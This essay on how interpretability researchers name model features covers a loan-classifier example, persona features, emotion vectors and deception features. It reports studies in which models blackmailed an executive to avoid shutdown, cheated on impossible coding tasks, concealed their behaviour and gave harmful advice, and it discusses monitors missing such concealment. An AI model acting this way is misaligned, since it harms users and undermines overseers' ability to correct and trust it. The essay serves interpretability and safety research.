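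In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On one view, whether a person has a belief is an objective matter of what is inside them, like whether they have a virus. On the other, it is a matter of interpretation, like whether they have style or talent. Zerilli's argument is compatible with either view. He says that as long as the beliefs we ascribe to a model help us predict it, our justification for ascribing them doesn't depend on whether they correspond to anything in the model.

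Because of that neutrality, nobody can refute a description of the whole system by failing to find a belief among the weights. It also means that the argument cannot support a psychological name for c. A statement about what c represents is a claim about something inside the classifier, like the claim that a person has a virus. To test it, we would have to check which applicants have c = 1 and what happens when we change c. Half of those applicants have a steady income and get their loans, so even the classifier's own decisions give little support to the name "unreliable".

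### Rudin's case for faithful explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, opposes using a second, simpler model to explain a complicated one. If the simpler model always agreed with the original, we could use it instead. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether their case is among them.

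An explanation can also match the decisions but be wrong about which inputs produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

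Zerilli grants that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading if the system used only age and criminal history, but considers it valuable if it predicts the scores. Such an explanation could reveal a pattern that deserves investigation, but for judging a particular decision, it has to be right about which inputs the system uses as well as about the score. In Zerilli's example of Hispanic heritage, the offender's legal challenge rests on the claim that the network uses heritage. If the network instead used something correlated with heritage, the offender might still have a complaint, but it would be a different complaint and call for a different remedy.

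Rudin instead proposes building models that people can understand from the start. One such model is a short list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

A rule list could also replace the loan classifier. It would approve anyone with a steady income, refuse anyone else with exactly one recent change, and approve the rest. The list reproduces all eight decisions and needs no separate explanation. Rudin also recommends scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points. Because these are linear rules, a scoring system over the three original answers could not make the same decisions. Somebody would first have to notice the pattern and add "exactly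 one change" as an input.

Rudin would expect a careful analyst to look for such inputs. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. Her argument is strongest for records like these, and similar ones such as loan applications, whose inputs already have a clear meaning. It is harder to apply to text, such as film reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues consider a linear model with five to ten inputs unsuitable for text.

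### Accurate rules that defy intuition

A faithful description of a rule may still leave us unable to judge it. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules are too numerous or complicated for anyone to follow, from nonintuitive models, whose rules may be simple but work for reasons nobody can sensibly explain. For the second kind, they cite the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to us based on the fruit we eat for breakfast.

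Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition to judge a rule that has been described to them, often without noticing. The snow rule is easy to judge this way because everyone knows that a husky can stand in snow. But machine learning is most valuable when it finds real patterns that people would never have thought of, and people cannot confirm or reject these by intuition. Requiring a causal explanation would not solve the problem, since the causes of human behaviour can be just as complicated and surprising.

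The loan classifier's rule is simple to apply, but it is not obvious why someone who has changed both address and employer should be a better risk than someone who has changed only one. The psychological description hides this difficulty. "The classifier believed Ana was unreliable" sounds like an ordinary reason for refusing a loan, so a reader may never ask why a second change would have made her count as reliable.

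Zerilli recognises part of the problem. He discusses a system that associates asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treat patients with asthma more aggressively. Once we know this, we can judge the system's advice. He accepts that when nobody can explain a correlation, even a detailed account of the system may not be enough. He also warns against rejecting a finding just because it conflicts with intuition. But if machine learning is most valuable where intuition fails, his argument does not apply to some of the cases that matter most.

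Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document how they built a model, including the alternatives they considered and the constraints they worked under. Such records can show whether the developers took reasonable care, though careful developers can still produce a bad rule. For the loan classifier, the developers should at least report how many past borrowers had changed both address and employer, and how many of those repaid.

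### What Ana needs to know

Ana needs to know which facts led to the refusal so she can correct any that are wrong. Rudin points out that errors arise easily in long questionnaires. If people enter 1% of answers incorrectly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error. Ana also needs to know what would have changed the decision, and whether the lender has a good reason for its rule.

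Many explanation methods would give her a ranked list of inputs. With the Shapley values calculated earlier, her list would be:

| Fact | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| No steady income | −1 |
| Recent change of address | −0.75 |
| Same employer | −0.75 |

The analysis of necessary reasons showed that any one of the three changes would have been enough to get Ana the loan. If she reads the contributions as penalties she could remove, she will wrongly conclude that no single change would have worked, because her score is −1, she needs a score above 0, and removing any one penalty would leave her at 0 or below.

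She might instead assume that changing a fact reverses the sign of its contribution. She would then correctly expect approval if she changed employer, because her score would be 0.5. But she would also expect an applicant who had changed employer and not address to score 2, whereas the classifier gives that applicant a score of −1 and refuses them.

With a baseline of no changes and no steady income, her employer would not appear on the list, and the result would be attributed entirely to her address. This calculation never uses the score of an applicant who has changed both address and employer. The list would be the same if the lender refused all such applicants, so Ana cannot learn from it that changing employer as well would have reversed the result.

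A better method for finding single-input scores would not solve this problem. Changing employer raises the score by 3 for someone who has recently moved and lowers it by 3 for someone who has not. A single number for "employer" cannot express both effects, so the explanation must also include when each applies.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision, such as having $1,000 less debt. Ana could learn from one that she would have received the loan if she had also changed employer. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person and that the decision may have to account for facts outside the database. Ana's form cannot show whether she could find a new job more easily than a steady income. She also would not learn from the counterfactual alone that changing employer helps only because she has moved.

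A short letter could give her the whole rule:

> We refuse applicants without a steady income who have recently changed either their address or their employer, but not both. You told us that you have changed your address, have the same employer and have no steady income. We would have approved your application if any one of these three answers had been different.

From this brief letter, Ana can predict every decision the classifier makes. Adding that the classifier "believed" its rule would give her no more information, and replacing the rule with "you seemed unreliable" would leave her unable to check the facts or see what would have changed the result. To justify the rule, the lender would still have to show from its records that people with exactly one change repay less often than people with both, and explain why it expects the difference to continue.

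## How names go wrong and how to test them

"Exactly one recent change" accurately describes the category c in the invented loan classifier, but an analyst might prefer a single word. Since everyone with c = 1 has recently changed address or employer, the analyst might call the category "unsettled". The word seems to fit every member. But it also implies that someone who has recently changed both is more unsettled and so belongs most of all, when the classifier actually excludes that person from the category.

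The analyst's error is to use a name that suggests inferences the category's extension does not support. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 60 have changed nothing recently, 15 only their address, 15 only their employer, and 10 both. The category contains the 30 who changed exactly one. "Changed something recently", a plainer version of "unsettled", applies to 40. It matches the category for 90 applicants and is wrong about the 10 who changed both. A lender who relied on it would tell those 10 that their recent changes had counted against them, although the classifier gave them the same scores as people who had changed nothing. Being right about 90 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a name that applied to nobody would be right about 70.

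This kind of naming is usually called "wishful mnemonics", a term from McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). A mnemonic here is the name a programmer gives to part of a program as a reminder of its purpose. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* gives UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as examples of names that researchers chose without evidence that they fit. Programmers usually name a part while writing it, but people name a learned category after training has produced it, so they at least have a chance to examine it first.

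### Different ways to be wrong

A name can be too broad, so that it covers cases outside the category, or too narrow, so that it misses cases inside it. It can also be both. Here are four names for c, applied to the same 100 people:

| Name | Wrongly included | Wrongly left out | Right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| changed something recently | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| moved house but kept the same job | 0 | 15 | 85 |
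| changed address | 10 | 15 | 75 |
| exactly one recent change | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A name may fit a feature's strong activations but not its weak ones. The hidden unit h1 is 2 for the ten applicants who changed both address and employer, and 1 for the thirty who changed only one. An analyst who looked only at the strongest examples would see only applicants who changed both, and would call the unit "changed both". That name would be wrong for 30 of the 40 applicants who activate the unit.

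A name can also describe accurately what activates a feature but mislead readers about what the feature does. "Changed both" describes exactly what activates h2, which adds 6 points to the score. Someone who knew only the name might expect h2 to count heavily against an applicant, since a single change already counts against people.

### How automatic naming works

A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands or millions of features, far too many for people to name by hand, so researchers get a language model to do it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers collect passages that activate a feature and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. The answer becomes the feature's label. There are several ways to score it:

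- In simulation, a model reads the label and some new passages, and predicts how active the feature will be at each point. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.
- In detection, a model reads the label and a mixture of passages, and picks out the ones that activate the feature. The score is the proportion it gets right.
- In steering, researchers strengthen or weaken the feature while the original model runs, and check whether the output changes in the way the label suggests.

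"Changed something recently" does well on all of these tests as a label for c. If a simulator predicts 1 for everyone who has changed something and 0 for everyone else, its predictions have a correlation of 0.80 with c over the 100 applicants. In a detection test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the label is right about all the members and about 60 out of every 70 non-members, for an average of 93%. It also passes an obvious steering test, because setting c to 0 gets Ana approved, as we would expect from the label.

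Simulation can expose a bad name if the simulator takes the name literally. Someone who reads "unsettled" as a matter of degree would predict 0 for no changes, 1 for one change and 2 for both, and the correlation would fall to 0.49. But the score also depends on how common the awkward cases are. If only one applicant in 100 had changed both and 69 had changed neither, "changed something recently" would score 0.98. As with the psychological explanations discussed earlier, the average score can be high even when the name fails completely for a small group.

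The naming model may also be unable to describe some features. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, examines pairs of features that seem unrelated in meaning but interfere strongly with each other inside a language model. Models shown such a pair usually failed to recognise the association. A naming model would probably have the same trouble with a single feature that combined two such meanings, and might describe only the more familiar one.

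### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Ronge and colleagues compared labels with behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model. They used a published set of sparse autoencoders, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 features each. Another model, o4-mini, had written the labels.

Some labels fit their features well. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso", and on their German and Japanese equivalents. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. A feature for regret, mourning and sadness also behaved as its label suggested.

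Another feature, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". It apparently responds to the letters "coff", which the model processes as a unit. When the researchers suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about people at a funeral lowering something, the model stopped writing "coffin" and used words such as "casket" instead. As a "coff" feature, it had a consistent trigger and effect, so the problem was the label. Similarly, a "Morocco" feature was active on "morsel" and "morals".

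Other labels failed in different ways:

- The label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was too narrow, because the feature was also active on a photographer's exposure settings.
- "Words related to coffee" was too broad for a feature that, among the coffee terms in the test, was active only on "frappuccino" and "arabica".
- "References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" belonged to a feature that was active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone.
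- A feature labelled as concerning climate change was active on more than 96% of all the words and word fragments in the text.
- Strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, with no mention of tennis. The model wrote about tennis only when the researchers doubled the steering strength.

The labels also didn't distinguish between similar features. Five features in layer 18 had labels about coffee, each with a different emphasis, such as café culture or cultural significance. The researchers wrote a list of ten terms to match each label and measured how active all five features were on every list. The feature whose label had inspired the list was the most active on only two of the five lists. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee", but they were active on different words and had different effects on the output.

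The researchers present these as examples and did not estimate how many labels are wrong. They could not check a representative sample, and they used a smaller model than the commercial ones whose features have attracted most attention. The results still matter to anyone who relies on a label, because they cannot tell from wording such as "references to coffee" whether the label is accurate. Ronge and colleagues also quote an earlier admission by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that some features may have additional meanings hidden among their weak activations, which labels based on the strongest examples would miss.

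### Persona features

A wrong "coffee" label is fairly easy to detect because everyone agrees on what coffee is. Names such as "toxic persona" are harder to check and concern more important behaviour. The best-known example comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a language model behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in one subject at a time. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

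The researchers compared the model's sparse autoencoder features before and after the extra training. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on a set of test prompts. They added each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. Feature #10 had the strongest effect.

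They named it "toxic persona" for several reasons. The passages that activated it most were mainly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It also activated strongly on jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a character. When they strengthened it, GPT-4o answered in the style of a comically evil character.

In the interventions, adding this direction made the original model give more misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the badly trained models give fewer. The researchers had picked the ten features by the effect of adding them, so the effect of subtracting them is more informative. Feature #10 also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the usual tests still found no misalignment.

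None of this depends on the name. A developer could use "feature #10" as a warning signal without any opinion about personas. The name implies that the feature represents a character with consistent traits, which the model takes on. The jailbreaks and the style of the steered answers support this claim, but other results complicate it. Strengthening the feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it give more factually incorrect answers, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to more incorrect answers. No single feature produced the same pattern of misbehaviour as any of the badly trained models. Of the other nine features, the researchers relate six to sarcasm, some loosely, and the remaining three have labels about fiction or first-person narrative. Feature #10 might therefore be called "writing in the voice of a nasty character", which describes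 a kind of text without implying a stable character.

Wang and colleagues call their account of personas plausible and say they have a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour. They also point out that their task was fairly easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could produce it reliably.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Training on bad examples strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in aligned models, and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates of misalignment. The researchers also searched a million web documents for possible origins of these features and found recurring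 stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. These results make it less likely that the original finding is peculiar to GPT-4o, but they fit the labels "toxic persona" and "writing in the voice of a nasty character" equally well.

### Emotion vectors

Researchers can also start with a name and look for a direction to match. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 words for emotions, such as "desperate" and "calm". For each word, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word or its synonyms. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main patterns that also occurred in neutral text. This gave them a direction for each emotion, called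 an "emotion vector".

A vector made this way contains whatever the stories for one emotion share, which may include more than the emotion. The researchers therefore tested such vectors on other material. The vectors were active on passages that fit their emotions in large collections of text, and on messages that implied an emotion without naming it. Their activations also changed as expected when messages differed only in a number, such as the dose of a painkiller someone had taken.

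*World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the story test using static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a story was enough to identify the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% by guessing, even though the stories avoided the emotion word. Success in recognising emotions in new stories is therefore weak evidence for anything beyond word associations. The experiment used newly written stories because the originals are not public, so it tests the method and not Claude itself. The painkiller test is harder to explain through word associations, and word averages cannot account for the effects of steering.

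Those effects were large. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant that faces being shut down and learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector led to blackmail in 72% of runs, and subtracting the same amount led to none. Adding "calm" also led to none, and subtracting it led to blackmail in 66% of runs. In another test, the model had to write code to meet impossible requirements. It cheated about 5% of the time when "desperate" was strongly subtracted and about 70% of the time when it was strongly added.

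These results fit the ordinary meanings of "desperate" and "calm", but others from the same experiments fit less well. Subtracting "nervous" made blackmail more common, although being less nervous ordinarily means being calmer. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Adding "angry" raised the rate up to a point but lowered it at high strengths, because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten with. We can invent a psychological explanation for each result after seeing it. For example, a person without nerves might have fewer scruples, but if subtracting "nervous" had made blackmail less common, we could just as easily have said that such a person would not panic. Only predictions made beforehand would show that the names help us anticipate the model's behavior.

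Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors may represent situations that people describe in emotional terms. The "desperate" vector, for example, would track something like "an agent with fewer and fewer options". Peiris applies the idea to Anthropic's published results on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In those results, activity in the "desperate" vector rose before the model cheated on a task and fell once it found a way to finish, even an illegitimate one. In one case, the vectors for "hopeful" and "satisfied" became active as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this odd for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing. That argument is weak, since people often feel satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. A better argument is that the vectors for "paranoia", an emotional state, and "perfectionist",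 a personality trait, both restrained destructive actions, perhaps because both put the model into a context that calls for caution.

Peiris also proposes checking whether the emotion vectors are active in some episodes in which the model concealed its behaviour. Anthropic had analysed these episodes, but had reported only sparse autoencoder features for them, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". If the emotion vectors were inactive, a monitor that watched for desperation would miss these episodes. This would be important for safety, but would not show whether "desperate" is the right name for the vector, which could represent desperation and still be irrelevant to concealment. To test the name, we would need cases in which a person is desperate or short of options, but not both. Examples might be a cheerful person solving a puzzle with only one legal move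 left, and a person who is desperate to impress a friend and has many ways to do it.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the vectors probably still reflect some peculiarities of the stories. They also found that the vectors follow the emotion relevant to the next few words, and apply equally to Claude, the user and fictional characters. They found no lasting emotional state that belongs to Claude, though they do not rule one out. They nevertheless use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on human emotion and produced through representations of emotion concepts. They say this does not imply subjective experience.

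With that definition, the term is defensible, but readers already have their own understanding of "emotion". *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that human emotions reorganise how people process information, for example by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions, and that the experiments do not show this in Claude. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) concludes that the best evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. "Emotion concept" therefore seems the better name, because it covers the steering experiments without suggesting that the model has a mood that lasts from one sentence to the next.

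### Deception features

"Deception" is also ambiguous because a feature with this name might respond to text about deception or be active when the model itself deceives someone. Williams and colleagues note that researchers use "feature" both for the internal part that carries a representation and for the content it represents. They also list questions that researchers must answer before inferring deception from a model's activations, including what deception is and whether current models have the mental states it requires.

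In ordinary usage, deceiving someone means intending to create a false belief. A feature could be active on most lies but have nothing to do with intention. It might respond to false statements, stories about fraud, or villainous language. Useful contrast cases include an honest newspaper report about a swindler, an innocent mistake, a sarcastic remark, and a misleading answer made entirely of true statements. If the feature is active on the newspaper report and inactive on the misleading answer, "deception" is a bad name for it, no matter how many lies activate it.

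Steering does not remove the ambiguity. If strengthening the feature makes a model say false things, then the feature can affect the truth of the model's answers, but it might do so by making the model imitate a fictional liar or write sarcastically. In the study by Vetter and colleagues, training on bad examples strengthened features for sarcasm and deception together, so the two are easy to confuse in practice.

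### Formulas, tags and new words

The most direct alternative to naming a category is to list its members, which is easy for c. Nobody can list every text that activates a feature in a language model, but a good sample would include typical members, weak members and near misses. For the feature in layer 29, readers learn more from the pair "coffee" and "coffin" than from the label.

A formula such as c = h1 − 2·h2 is exact and has no unwanted associations, but we have to work out which applicants satisfy it. In a language model, the corresponding formula may involve thousands of numbers. Such a formula is useful for repeating an experiment, but Ana wouldn't understand it.

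An arbitrary tag, such as "feature #10", is short and carries no associations, so replacing a name with a tag is a good way to find out how much of a conclusion depends on the name. The experiments still support the claim that subtracting feature #10 reduces misaligned answers, but we also need the evidence about jailbreaks and style to claim that feature #10 makes the model adopt a character. However, people can't remember thousands of tags, and tags don't help them think of new experiments.

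*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) recommends inventing new words. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and argue that familiar words encourage researchers to see human concepts where there are none. Their example is a single unit in a language model that researchers called the "sentiment neuron" because its activation matched the positive or negative tone of film reviews fairly well. They would call its category "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has discovered.

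The researchers also want words that help people both control a model and understand it. In a demonstration, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. People could then use the words in prompts to control the length or variety of the answers. Another new word stood for the model's own standard of a good answer and helped the researchers study that standard.

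Some evidence supports their premise. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 language models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer properties connected with emotions and internal states. Their patterns never correlated with people's above 0.37, whereas groups of people correlated with each other above 0.9. When the models rated words on scales the researchers supplied, the best reached 0.76, against an estimated human limit of 0.89, so the difference depends partly on how we ask. The main experiments also concern the words models produce, which may not match the categories they use internally.

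Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are enough, because we can always describe an unfamiliar concept at greater length. They reply that a long description is awkward to use and hard to combine with other words, as it would be if we had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". They mention concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players and that researchers taught to four top grandmasters. The awkwardness of long descriptions is a good reason to coin a word for a category that people will discuss often, but a category like c, which four words describe accurately, hardly needs one.

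A new word also doesn't establish what a category contains. If we called c "blorp", we would still have to find out whether people with both changes are blorps. A subscript is easy to ignore, so readers who see "sentiment" with a subscript M will probably still think of ordinary sentiment. That helps them remember the category but brings back the associations the subscript was meant to prevent.

### Names as working hypotheses

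Ordinary names are convenient, but a better reason to use them is that they give us something to test. Ronge and colleagues report that some of Anthropic's researchers have suggested treating automatic labels as hypotheses about what features might represent. To be testable, a hypothesis should go beyond the evidence already collected. From the name "unsettled", but not from the tag "c", we can predict how the classifier will treat people who have changed both address and employer. A single application is enough to refute that prediction and show that the category is stranger than it seemed.

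The same is true of the laboratory examples. The name "desperate" gives researchers a reason to study what happens when a model keeps failing at a task, and to check whether "calm" has the opposite effect. "Persona" suggests looking for the feature in prompts that ask a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues say their sparse autoencoder immediately gave them hypotheses to test by intervention. They could hardly have formed those hypotheses from a list of 2.1 million numbers. They also say they made faster progress with the autoencoder than with simpler methods.

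This defence applies only while someone is willing to drop the name. A name becomes harmful when people treat it as a finding, for example when a monitoring system reports "no deception" because a feature with that label is inactive. That report relies on everything the word implies, including what nobody has tested. How much we test a name should therefore depend on how we use it. A rough label is good enough for deciding which feature to examine next, but not for telling Ana why the lender refused her.

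### A test for a name

The following procedure needs access to the model's activations and some way of changing them. The examples use c and the name "unsettled".

1. Give the category a neutral tag and collect cases from the whole range of its activation, including weak activations and zero. For c, the collection should contain all four combinations of changes.
2. Before looking at how the model treats any further cases, write down what the name implies. State which cases should belong, which should belong most strongly and how the category should affect the output. "Unsettled" implies that people with both changes belong most strongly.
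3. Write down the best rival description, preferably one without psychological words, and find cases on which it disagrees with the name. "Unsettled" and "exactly one recent change" disagree about people with both changes.
4. Run these cases and report the results for each group separately. "Right about 90 out of 100" conceals the failure, while "right about 0 of the 10 who changed both" reveals it.
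5. Change the activation in both directions, and include cases for which the name and its rival predict different effects. If c meant "unsettled", setting it to 0 should help an applicant with both changes. It makes no difference, because c is already 0. In a large network, compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same size, and check that outputs which should stay the same do so.
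6. Replace the name with the tag in every conclusion and see which conclusions the evidence still supports. "Having c = 1 took 3 points off Ana's score" passes. "The classifier refused Ana because she is unsettled" does not.
7. If the name has failed for any group, choose a narrower one or state the exception wherever the name appears.
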